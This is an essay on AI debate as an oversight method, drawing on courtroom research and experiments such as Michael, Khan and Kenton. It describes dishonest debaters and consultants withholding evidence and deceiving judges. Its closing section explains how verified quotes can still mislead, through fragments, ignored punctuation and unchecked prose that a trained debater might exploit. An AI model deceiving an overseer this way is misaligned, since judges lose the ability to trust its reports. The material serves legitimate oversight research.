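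The neutral students passed on almost exactly the balance of facts they had found, while the partisans sent almost nothing that hurt their own client. When the facts were evenly split, two opposing partisans gave the decision-maker an even split. When the facts ran 25% to 75%, they passed on about 36% to 64%, so the weaker side looked stronger than it was. Opposing partisans didn't provide more information either, as every kind of pair sent about 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between them.

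The purchases roughly explain the shift. The partisan with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, of which about 7 were favourable, and the partisan with the strong case bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each sends only the favourable facts, the balance is 7 to 13, or 35% to 65%. If both had bought 20 facts, they would have sent 5 and 15, and the balance would have stayed at 25% to 75%. So the distortion came from unequal effort, and one-sided presentation alone would not have produced it.

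These averages also imply that the partisan with the weak case held about 21 damaging facts, roughly eight more than the opponent had bought. The students worked in separate cubicles and had no discovery stage, so the opponent couldn't demand those eight. If the opponent had obtained and presented them, and both students had otherwise found much the same facts, the balance would have returned to about 25% to 75%. This is a fairly good argument for discovery, but Lind and colleagues did not test it.

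They do point out that the shift could be useful. The first facts an investigator finds may be unrepresentative by chance, and extra effort from the side they hurt would then make up for that. If they are representative, the same effort hides how strong the other side's case is. The experiment can't show which is more common in real disputes, because the experimenters set the balance themselves.

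When a partisan faced a neutral student, the balance always moved towards the partisan's side, from 50% to 60%, from 25% to about 33%, and from 75% to 88%. The neutral student reported both sides' facts fairly, but this didn't offset the partisan's one-sided reporting.

The experiment was small, with eight to ten students in each condition, and Lind and colleagues measured what the students sent, not what a judge would have decided. AI debaters that already have the same short story don't have to gather evidence, so the findings on effort are more relevant to debaters that must look for it.

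### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters of the documents

Real lawyers can't know how much evidence there was to find. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) estimated how much there was for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers could search just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for any word or combination of words, using an IBM system called STAIRS.

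The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least that share to defend the case.

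Blair and Maron then calculated precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieves. Precision was easy to calculate because the lawyers had read everything they retrieved. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents, and asked the lawyers to judge them without saying where they came from.

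Across the 40 requests Blair and Maron measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Recall for single requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. At the average rates, a lawyer who retrieved 100 documents would have 79 relevant ones and be missing more than 300 others. These figures overstate recall, because Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents in the parts of the collection they hadn't sampled.

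These lawyers had every reason to find the documents, but they probably stopped so early because they saw only what the search returned. About four in five of those documents were relevant, so the search seemed to be working. When the lawyers ran searches themselves on five requests, their average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Blair and Maron blame the method, which works only if the searcher can guess the exact words used in the relevant documents.

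Salton (1986) described STAIRS as typical of the text search systems then in use. Lawyers now also use software that learns from examples which documents are relevant, so 20% is not a good estimate of what they find today. But they still can't tell what a search missed from how relevant its results look, so someone has to sample the documents left behind. An AI debater that searches a large collection could also mistake relevant results for a complete search, and the judge, who sees even less of the collection, would be less able to notice.

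### Evidence withheld in wrongful convictions

Sometimes one side withholds evidence. The best-known figures come from the National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities that collects cases in which officials cleared a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence. In *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, Gross, Possley and colleagues (2021) studied the first 2,400 cases and found that officials had concealed evidence pointing to the defendant's innocence in 44% of them. Concealment was the most common kind of misconduct. Prosecutors were responsible for most of it, and police for a good deal.

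The share has been higher recently. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists undisclosed exculpatory evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations in 2024 (65%). Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reprints the figures for 2025, which show such evidence in 55 of 97 cases (57%).

One of the 2024 cases was Sandra Hemme's. She falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri at 20 and spent more than 43 years in prison. A court threw out her conviction after exculpatory evidence was discovered that the prosecution had not disclosed. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), some of the withheld evidence concerned what another man had done in the months around the murder. Her new lawyers had first hoped for a DNA test, but almost none of the physical evidence still existed.

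These figures don't show that the withheld evidence would have changed the verdict. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) helps with that question by comparing 260 wrongful convictions with 200 "near misses", in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but dropped the case or lost at trial. The prosecution's failure to disclose favourable evidence was one of ten factors that helped distinguish the two groups. False confessions were about equally common in both.

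However, 182 of the 200 near misses ended in dismissal, and their files were much thinner than those of the wrongful convictions. Lawyers may spend decades searching a convicted prisoner's file for withheld evidence, but few people would keep looking after charges are dismissed. Some of the difference may therefore come from how hard people looked.

Exonerations are also far from a random sample of wrongful convictions. Homicides make up 42% of the exonerations that Gross counted but less than 1% of felony convictions. He estimates that, compared with robbery, the rate of exonerations per conviction is about 8.5 times as high for rape, 37 times as high for murder without a death sentence, and 210 times as high for death sentences. DNA evidence explains the gap between rape and robbery. Courts and innocence organisations scrutinise murder convictions, and death sentences in particular, far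 more closely than others, while people with short sentences usually serve them without trying to clear their name.

Publicity also affects which exonerations are known, because no official body records them and the Registry finds most of them through the news. Futrell's release got no coverage, and the Registry learned of it only because its staff happened to know his lawyer.

Two selection effects probably inflate the figures for withheld evidence. The Registry over-represents serious crimes, where misconduct is more common, and the discovery of a hidden document can itself lead to an exoneration, as it did for Hemme. On the other hand, nobody can count the documents that are still hidden. The 44% is therefore not an estimate for wrongful convictions in general, and it is an even weaker guide to ordinary trials.

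### What courts can do about a gap

Criminal defendants have weaker rights to discovery than civil litigants. Whitebread's *Discovery* quotes the Supreme Court's 1977 statement that "there is no general constitutional right to discovery in a criminal case." Prosecutors do have a constitutional duty, under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and important enough to matter to the outcome. But the prosecutor usually decides which evidence qualifies, and the defence can't easily object when evidence it doesn't know about is left out.

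The instruction that a jury may assume destroyed evidence was unfavourable also has limits. If the lumberyard lost the email through carelessness and wasn't trying to keep it from the company, Rule 37 forbids the instruction and allows only the measures needed to repair the harm. So before giving the instruction, the court has to know that something relevant is gone, that the party should have kept it, and why it didn't.

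The tools differ in how much somebody has to know about the party's files.

| Tool | What the court needs to know | Does someone have to inspect the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Barring a party from using a document it failed to disclose | Whether the other side received it | No |
| Rejecting a claim of privilege | What kind of document it is, and sometimes what it says | Sometimes; the judge may read it in private |
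| Penalising a false certificate of complete disclosure | What the party had and could have found | Usually |
| Telling the jury to assume the worst about destroyed evidence | What is gone, and why | Usually, unless a witness or another document reveals the loss |
| Enforcing a prosecutor's duty to disclose | What the police and prosecutors hold | Usually |

The first tool works without inspection because the party reveals the document by trying to use it. When a party wants to keep a document hidden, the court depends on someone with access to the files and a reason to look. In civil cases this is mostly the opponent. For wrongful convictions it is often an innocence organisation or a conviction integrity unit, a team inside a prosecutor's office that re-examines old cases. The National Registry of Exonerations reports that one or both took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, usually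 long after the trial. Gross, Possley and colleagues found that discipline was uncommon for officials who committed misconduct, especially prosecutors.

### Could an AI debate have an inspector?

In a hidden-source debate, the experimenters have the whole story, and their software already searches it to verify quotes. They could easily give the story to a third reader, who would tell the judge when the debaters have left out something important.

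The inspector must know which passages matter, but one that can reliably pick them out can probably answer the question as well, so the debate would add little. If the inspector is an AI system that nobody has reason to trust, the judge just has one more claim to weigh. Michael and colleagues rejected the neutral magistrate for much the same reason.

Letting the opponent inspect the evidence, as civil courts do, seems more promising because the opponent doesn't have to be neutral. Two debaters given the same story can already do this. If they search for evidence separately, the software could log every search they run and every document they open, and show each debater the other's log. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, such a log would have revealed the eight damaging facts. Courts have no equivalent because a lawyer's research is mostly protected from the other side, but an AI debater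 has no obvious claim to that protection. The software could also copy the first tool in the table by rejecting any document that a debater hadn't shared.

But a log doesn't cover what a model learned in training, or documents that neither debater opened. The opponent may also read a document and miss its significance, which is more likely if both debaters are copies of the same model.

Developers could also audit a random sample of finished debates by having people read the whole source and penalising any debater that had left out something important. Because the sample would be random, unlike exonerations, the audits could be used to estimate how often debaters withhold important information. This would work well for debates about short stories. But debate is meant for questions whose sources people can't read or understand unaided, so auditors would need help from AI systems, which they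 would also have to check.

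## How accurate are judges who see only quotes, and judges who see everything?

Audits like that would count omissions. Most debate experiments measure something simpler, which is how often the judge picks the right answer.

A debate could improve the judge's accuracy in two ways. It could give the judge evidence they would otherwise lack, such as a sentence from a story, or it could help them weigh evidence they already have, such as by pointing out that a proof skips a step. When only the debaters can read the source, both may happen at once, and a single accuracy figure can't separate the two effects. When the judge can also see everything, the debate can add little evidence, so any gain must come mostly from better weighing.

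Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave their participants the same facts whether one person or two advocates presented them, so the benefit they found from using two advocates came from how participants weighed the facts. An AI debate that succeeds because it gives the judge missing quotes therefore doesn't support their courtroom finding.

### Choosing which pixels the judge sees

Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would work between systems more capable than people, but in 2018 the available systems were mostly less capable. The researchers therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, in their words replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Most later experiments have used the same substitution.

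In their image game, two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. The honest player claims the true digit and the liar claims another. They take turns revealing one inked pixel until the judge has four or six. The judge is an image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels. Neither player can lie about a pixel, but the liar can pick pixels that make a 4 look like a 9. Before each move, a search program tries thousands of continuations against the judge, so both sides play close to their best.

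| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change the lie | Honest player wins, liar must name the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column aren't quite comparable with those for random pixels. With random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, but when both players have committed to an answer it compares only two, although the honest player must beat all nine possible lies in separate games to count as the winner. The third column gives a fairer estimate of the gain, because the judge again considers all ten digits and any wrong guess is a win for the liar. That gain is 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is still a good result, since a player who wants to mislead the judge chooses half of the pixels.

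In that fairer comparison, all of the gain comes from delivery, because only the choice of pixels changes. The judge is the same classifier throughout and receives no arguments.

The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player with a 5 couldn't counter a claim that it was an 8 by showing the blank space where an 8 has ink.

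Random pixels are also a weak baseline, because a single helper might choose better ones too. The later project *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* used the pixel game again, partly to compare debate with consultancy.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a debate game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Only the two debaters see the photograph. They talk to the judge, and each may reveal a single pixel. The judge can still learn about pixels that neither debater reveals. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can reasonably believe her. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

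### People debating a hidden story

Michael and colleagues ran their story debates between February and August 2023. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They picked hard questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. They also left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. The wrong answer in each debate was the one that careful readers most often named as the best distractor.

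Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A confident mistake lowers the score far more than a few extra rounds do. Suppose a judge takes two extra rounds and ends 90% sure of an answer. If that answer is right, the score is −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If it is wrong, p is 0.1 and the score is −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42.

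| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04). It also took fewer rounds and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%, so the amount of evidence can't explain its advantage. Either the debate judges saw more relevant quotes, or they could make better use of what they saw.

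Judges did worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who stays at 50% confidence and stops immediately scores −1, which is better than the average score in every setting except human debate. Even in human debate, a judge who reached the same verdicts but always reported 84% confidence would have averaged better than −0.8. Overconfidence lowered the scores in part, since judges of human debates were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

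Judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated than when it acted as a consultant, probably because it argued poorly. It quoted less than half as much new text as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

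The comparison is imperfect because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, so the mix of participants varied between settings. All 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and six belonged to the research team. Michael and colleagues partly checked for such problems, but with p = 0.04, even a small bias between the settings could make the difference statistically insignificant.

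Even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it ambiguous in 10% of cases and leaned towards "incorrect" in another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, though it could be higher if debaters could guess the intended answer to a flawed question. Random guessing would score 50%, so human debate covered about four-fifths of the distance from there to the ceiling, and human consultancy a little over half.

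Some judges did much better than others. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. A judge who is right 84% of the time would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting 36 in a row right. The streak is less surprising because these two were picked out afterwards as the best, but real differences in skill still seem likely. The 84% average is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a particular judge would be.

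### What went wrong in the failed debates

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A mistake could have several causes, and the table lists the main causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
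| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The question itself was faulty | 4% | 13% |

In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the evidence that would have settled the question, because the consultant had a reason to hide it and nobody else could supply it. In a debate, an opponent can supply it, which is the strongest sign in the experiment that debate works by getting evidence to the judge.

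But an opponent can supply only what it notices. In 11 of the 24 failed debates, the honest debater had the whole story and still left out something important. Edward Carter's lawyer failed in much the same way by doing nothing to prove that Carter was in custody at the time of the rape. Whether a consultant concealed a passage or an honest debater overlooked it makes little difference to the judge.

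Other failures involved how judges weighed the arguments. In nine of the debates, the honest side made a clear argument that the judge didn't take in, and in six, the judge stopped before either side could answer the other's opening. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in such cases, which would be an easy change.

Michael and colleagues also think that debate helps judges weigh claims in a way these figures don't capture, because a judge can give more credit to a claim that an informed opponent leaves unanswered. This would explain how judges did better with less quoted text. But they didn't vary the quotes and the opponent separately, so they can't say how much of the 10-point gain came from this effect.

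### Language models debating a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, but language models did all the arguing. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants had up to 300 words, so that both kinds of transcript had the same maximum length. Some judges were language models and others were people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

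| Judge | Direct answering, no story | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For model judges, debate recovered about 60% of the gap between answering blind and reading the story. The equivalent for people is harder to calculate. Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges who had the story, and instead cite the 89% accuracy of QuALITY's own careful readers on hard questions. They also measured people's unaided accuracy, 60%, on a separate set of 24 questions that may have been somewhat easier or harder, so debate's 28-point improvement over unaided answering is approximate. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy is more reliable because both methods were tested on the same questions.

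Unlike Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debate between models beat consultancy. Their debaters were newer and had a stronger selection procedure behind them. (They also studied what happens as debaters become more persuasive, which raises separate questions.)

The causes of error were similar to those in the human debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get key evidence from the consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotes poorly, often leaving out a sentence from the story that clearly proved its case or disproved one of its opponent's claims. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

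Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript. This is surprising, because a judge who can ask about a gap should be better able to fill it. Perhaps the judges didn't know what to ask, or the debaters had already raised the main points.

Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotes than when it saw both the quotes and the arguments. For that judge, the arguments seem to have done more harm than good, so the benefit of the debate must have come from delivering the quotes rather than from helping the judge weigh them.

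The other result, from human judges, is less clear. Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A larger panel should not have helped so much if most of the failed debates had lacked the right quote, so the judges presumably differed in how well they weighed the same material. But Khan and colleagues point out that pooling may also have evened out differences in how well the honest debater performed, and they leave open which mattered more.

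### When the judge can look at the source

If debate mainly delivers evidence, it should help less when the judge already has access to the source. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest experiments of this kind, two studies from 2022 in which judges had 90 seconds with the story and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. In one study each side made a single argument, and in the other it could also respond to its opponent once.

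Michael and colleagues offer several explanations for why their debates worked and the earlier ones didn't. Their judges could ask questions. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another reply. And their judges couldn't skim the story, whereas Parrish's judges could, and may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters' excerpts.

The last explanation now looks the most plausible. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from the judge's questions. Neither they nor later researchers found that extra rounds made model judges more accurate. But the evidence on rounds comes from model debaters, which may use extra rounds less well than people do, so it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

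Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which nothing was hidden. They had GPT-4 debate GPT-4 before a GPT-4 judge on ten sets of questions. On all but TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, the judge did worse than the same model working alone. GPT-4 debaters didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. These experiments were not a very good test, because they were a side project with models that are now old, and the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. But they suggest that a judge who can work on the question directly may get little from the debate.

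*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this much more thoroughly, with nine tasks and 128 questions per task. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The paper compares how well each judge did with a debate and when answering directly. The table leaves out the task with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

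| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with answering without it | Nothing hidden: debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all four judges did better when Kenton and colleagues gave them the article instead. Even a weak model was more accurate after reading the article than after hearing two stronger models debate it. This is expected if a debate gives the judge only part of the evidence and the article gives all of it.

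When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate had little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With debate, one of the two most informative judges improved slightly and the other didn't improve significantly. On the image questions, debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

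Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, including those where the judge could already see all the evidence. But the second debater may have done little more than undo the harm done by the first, rather than help the judge weigh the evidence. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and on the image questions the judge with a consultant did significantly worse than the judge alone. Beating consultancy is therefore a weak test on these tasks, and a judge who can see everything should be able to do better with debate than by answering alone.

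Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it preferred. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been equally accurate. Here consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than a debate in which one side did the same, but judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer in the debate. The better arrangement depends on how often the stronger model is wrong and how much its mistakes matter. For training, Kenton and colleagues put more weight on catching mistakes, since a judge who approves them would reinforce them.

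They leave open the possibility that debate can improve weighing. Language models get a lot of practice at answering questions and presumably very little at judging debates, so training them as judges might change the result. Kenton and colleagues also tested only debaters that hadn't been trained to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate.

### A critic for an answer that everyone can see

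More recent evidence supports the weighing explanation better, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison procedure is a version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it would reject, so this version is harder to beat than the usual one.

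The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its score on correct solutions with its score on incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything can't do well on this measure, even if most of the solutions are correct. The researchers also reviewed a selection of the transcripts to see how the judges reached their verdicts. The last two columns show how often a judge that gave the right verdict had done some checking of its own.

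| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

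The critic helped in three of the five pairings, and the differences in the other two were indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A proposer who defends its own work makes the judge more willing to accept it, whether or not it is right. The critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. The judge could in principle have found these alone, since it saw the whole problem. The critic's help is therefore much closer to improving how the judge weighs visible evidence than to revealing hidden evidence, although it also saves the judge a search.

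*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after a critic had spoken.

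The condition about the critic's ability is well supported for a sample of only five pairings. The one about checking is harder to assess. In the two failures, the critic had no advantage to pass on, so careful checking might not have helped. In the successes, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic's verdict. The high rates of checking count against copying, but these judges checked nearly as often when there was no critic. A better test would pair a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check. The researchers describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings.

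It is also doubtful that the gain came from debate itself. In the successful pairings, verdicts based on the opening statements alone agreed with verdicts based on the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time, so the rebuttals changed few verdicts. The critic is also free to agree with the proposer, so these judges benefited from one capable reader's independent opinion rather than from a contest between two lawyers. On the programming problems, however, adding more one-sided advocacy in the form of a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate.

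### Should experimenters hide the source?

Kenton and colleagues object that the hidden-source design limits the judge "artificially". Future AI systems will probably differ from their supervisors in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and a judge who hasn't read a story is a poor model of someone who can't follow an argument. If debate works in these experiments because it gives the judge quotes, it may not work when the judge has all the material but doesn't understand it.

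Michael and colleagues chose the design for nearly the opposite reason, to imitate debates in which the debaters know far more than the judge. A judge who can skim the story may pay little attention to the debaters, as perhaps happened in Parrish's studies, and then we learn little about debate. Hiding the story forces the judge to depend on the debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of gap between debaters and judge, and that larger gaps in knowledge or differences in reasoning skill might give other results.

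Khan and colleagues also give a practical reason for creating the gap by hiding the text. It lets researchers use the strongest available model as the judge, which matters because weaker models were too easily distracted to judge debates well. They also found that a story of this length contains quotes that make a wrong answer look plausible, while a model asked to defend a wrong answer to a mathematics problem often gave up.

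Some of these reasons are weaker now. Irving and colleagues hid the image because they had no systems with a large enough advantage in ability. By 2026, researchers could find such gaps between existing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash, which judged its solutions, solved 12.5%. So experimenters can study differences in ability directly, at least where they can check the answers.

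Hiding the source is still a reasonable way to model a body of material too large for the judge to read. With this use in mind, Michael and colleagues point out that their judges needed only 3.5% of the story. But each story was short enough to read in about half an hour, and short quotations could usually support the answers to its questions. How well the result carries over to a million documents depends on whether the debaters can find the right few sentences, and failing to find them was already the most common problem in the failed debates about a single story. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a judge who has time to read the source should simply read it.

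## What does a verified quote prove, and what can it leave out?

In a hidden-source debate, software checks the quotes against the story, so a debater can't pass off an invented line as real. The debater still chooses which real lines the judge sees and where each quote begins and ends.

### How the software checks a quote

Khan and colleagues told their debaters to put tags around any words they took from the story. The software strips the punctuation from the quote and the story, converts both to lower case, and searches the story for the quote as one unbroken string. It then relabels the quote as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check words in ordinary quotation marks without the tags, and judges are supposed to treat these as unverified too.

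A debater who gets one word of a quote wrong receives the same label as one who makes up a whole sentence. Khan and colleagues separated the two only in a later analysis, where they counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no overlap with the story on their similarity measure. Weaker debaters produced more fakes, while stronger ones used longer verified quotes.

Quote verification can miss some changes of meaning. "He did not stop, because he was afraid" describes a man who kept going out of fear. Without the comma, it can describe a man who stopped for some other reason. Software that ignores punctuation would treat the two as identical. A debater could also quote only a fragment, such as "he took the money" from "Nobody believed that he took the money". A debater trained to win might learn to use such gaps.

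The software itself can shorten a quote. Khan and colleagues rejected arguments that broke the word limit, but when too few acceptable ones remained, they cut an overlong one to fit. If the cut fell inside a quote, the software closed the tags so it could still check the remaining words. A note at the end of the argument showed that text was missing.

Human judges in this experiment saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges saw the labels as text and were told to trust only verified quotes. The debaters saw the labels from the next round on, so they could point out an opponent's unverified quote.

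Kenton and colleagues used much the same tool but asked for "passages" instead of "quotes", because models asked for quotes had often looked for something a character said and found nothing to extract from articles without characters. They also told debaters that they would lose points for unverified passages and gain points for showing that an opponent's passage was misleading. The software can only verify passages, so debaters have to point out the misleading ones themselves.

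When a debate draws on several documents, the judge also needs to know which one each quote comes from. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the researchers told debaters to attach a web address to each piece of evidence they highlighted. The address identifies the claimed source but doesn't show whether that page is reliable.

### Removing the quotes and switching the labels

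Khan and colleagues ran a test in which GPT-4-Turbo served as debaters, consultants and judge. The judge did best with quotes alone, worse with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. This was true of both debate and consultancy. Arguments alone gave the worst results because an adviser defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotes. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because people find a transcript with arguments more natural to read.

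This is good evidence that checked quotes help, but it doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the extra evidence, since removing the quotes removes both.

A second test comes closer to isolating the label's effect. Khan and colleagues took finished transcripts on 150 questions and changed one side's labels from verified to unverified, without changing the words. With their first instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate whichever side they relabelled, so it gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. After they rewrote the instructions to explain the verification system more explicitly, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

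So a label has no effect unless the judge heeds it, and a model judge may need firm instructions to do so. The test also shows that a wrong label misleads a judge that obeys it, because the relabelled quotes were still genuine. An honest debater could therefore lose good evidence through a harmless one-word error in a quote. This seems to have been rare, since Khan and colleagues blamed an honest side's unverified quotes for 3% of the failed consultancies with human judges and none of the failed debates.

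People may need less prompting to rely on quotes. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. That is sensible when the alternative is an advocate's own prose, but it also means that a well-chosen misleading quote could badly mislead a judge.

### Three quotes about a map

Suppose a hidden story contains this invented paragraph, and the question is whether Ren sold the captain's map.

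> "I sold it," Ren told the captain. The captain sent a guard to search the cabin, and the guard found a map under a loose board, dry and neatly folded. Ren looked at the floor. The buyer had the real one. This was the copy Ren had drawn at night, and he had got the coastline wrong.

Alice argues that Ren sold the map, and quotes what he told the captain, "I sold it". Bob argues that he didn't, and quotes a line about the guard, "under a loose board he found a map, dry and neatly folded". Bob adds that Ren must have lied to the captain, perhaps to protect somebody. The software verifies both quotes. A judge who has seen only these two might well side with Bob, since the map the guard found looks like better evidence than a sailor's word. Alice then settles the question by quoting "The buyer had the real one".

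The whole dispute depends on the difference between "a map" and "the map". If Bob had put tags around "he found the map", the software would have caught the error, because the story has "a map". But the software doesn't check Bob's own prose, so he can still write, right next to a verified quote, that the guard found the map.

Verifying a quote shows that its words appear in the source in the same order, but it doesn't establish several other things a judge might assume.

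| What the judge might assume | How a verified quote could still mislead |
|---|---|
| The words are true | "I sold it" would match just as well if Ren were lying |
| The context doesn't change their meaning | The full line could have been "You want me to say I sold it" |
| They are typical of the source | On whether Ren is honest, a debater could quote his one honest remark and skip twenty lies |
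| Nothing important is missing | Bob's quote ends two sentences before the buyer appears |

How much the first row matters depends on the source. In fiction, the narrator's word usually settles what happened, but a character's doesn't. Quotes from a news article can all match its text even if the whole article is wrong. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the "article" was an expert's explanation of the right answer to a science question. Accurate quotes from such a text are much stronger evidence than those from most documents, so results from that task may make the method look better than it is.

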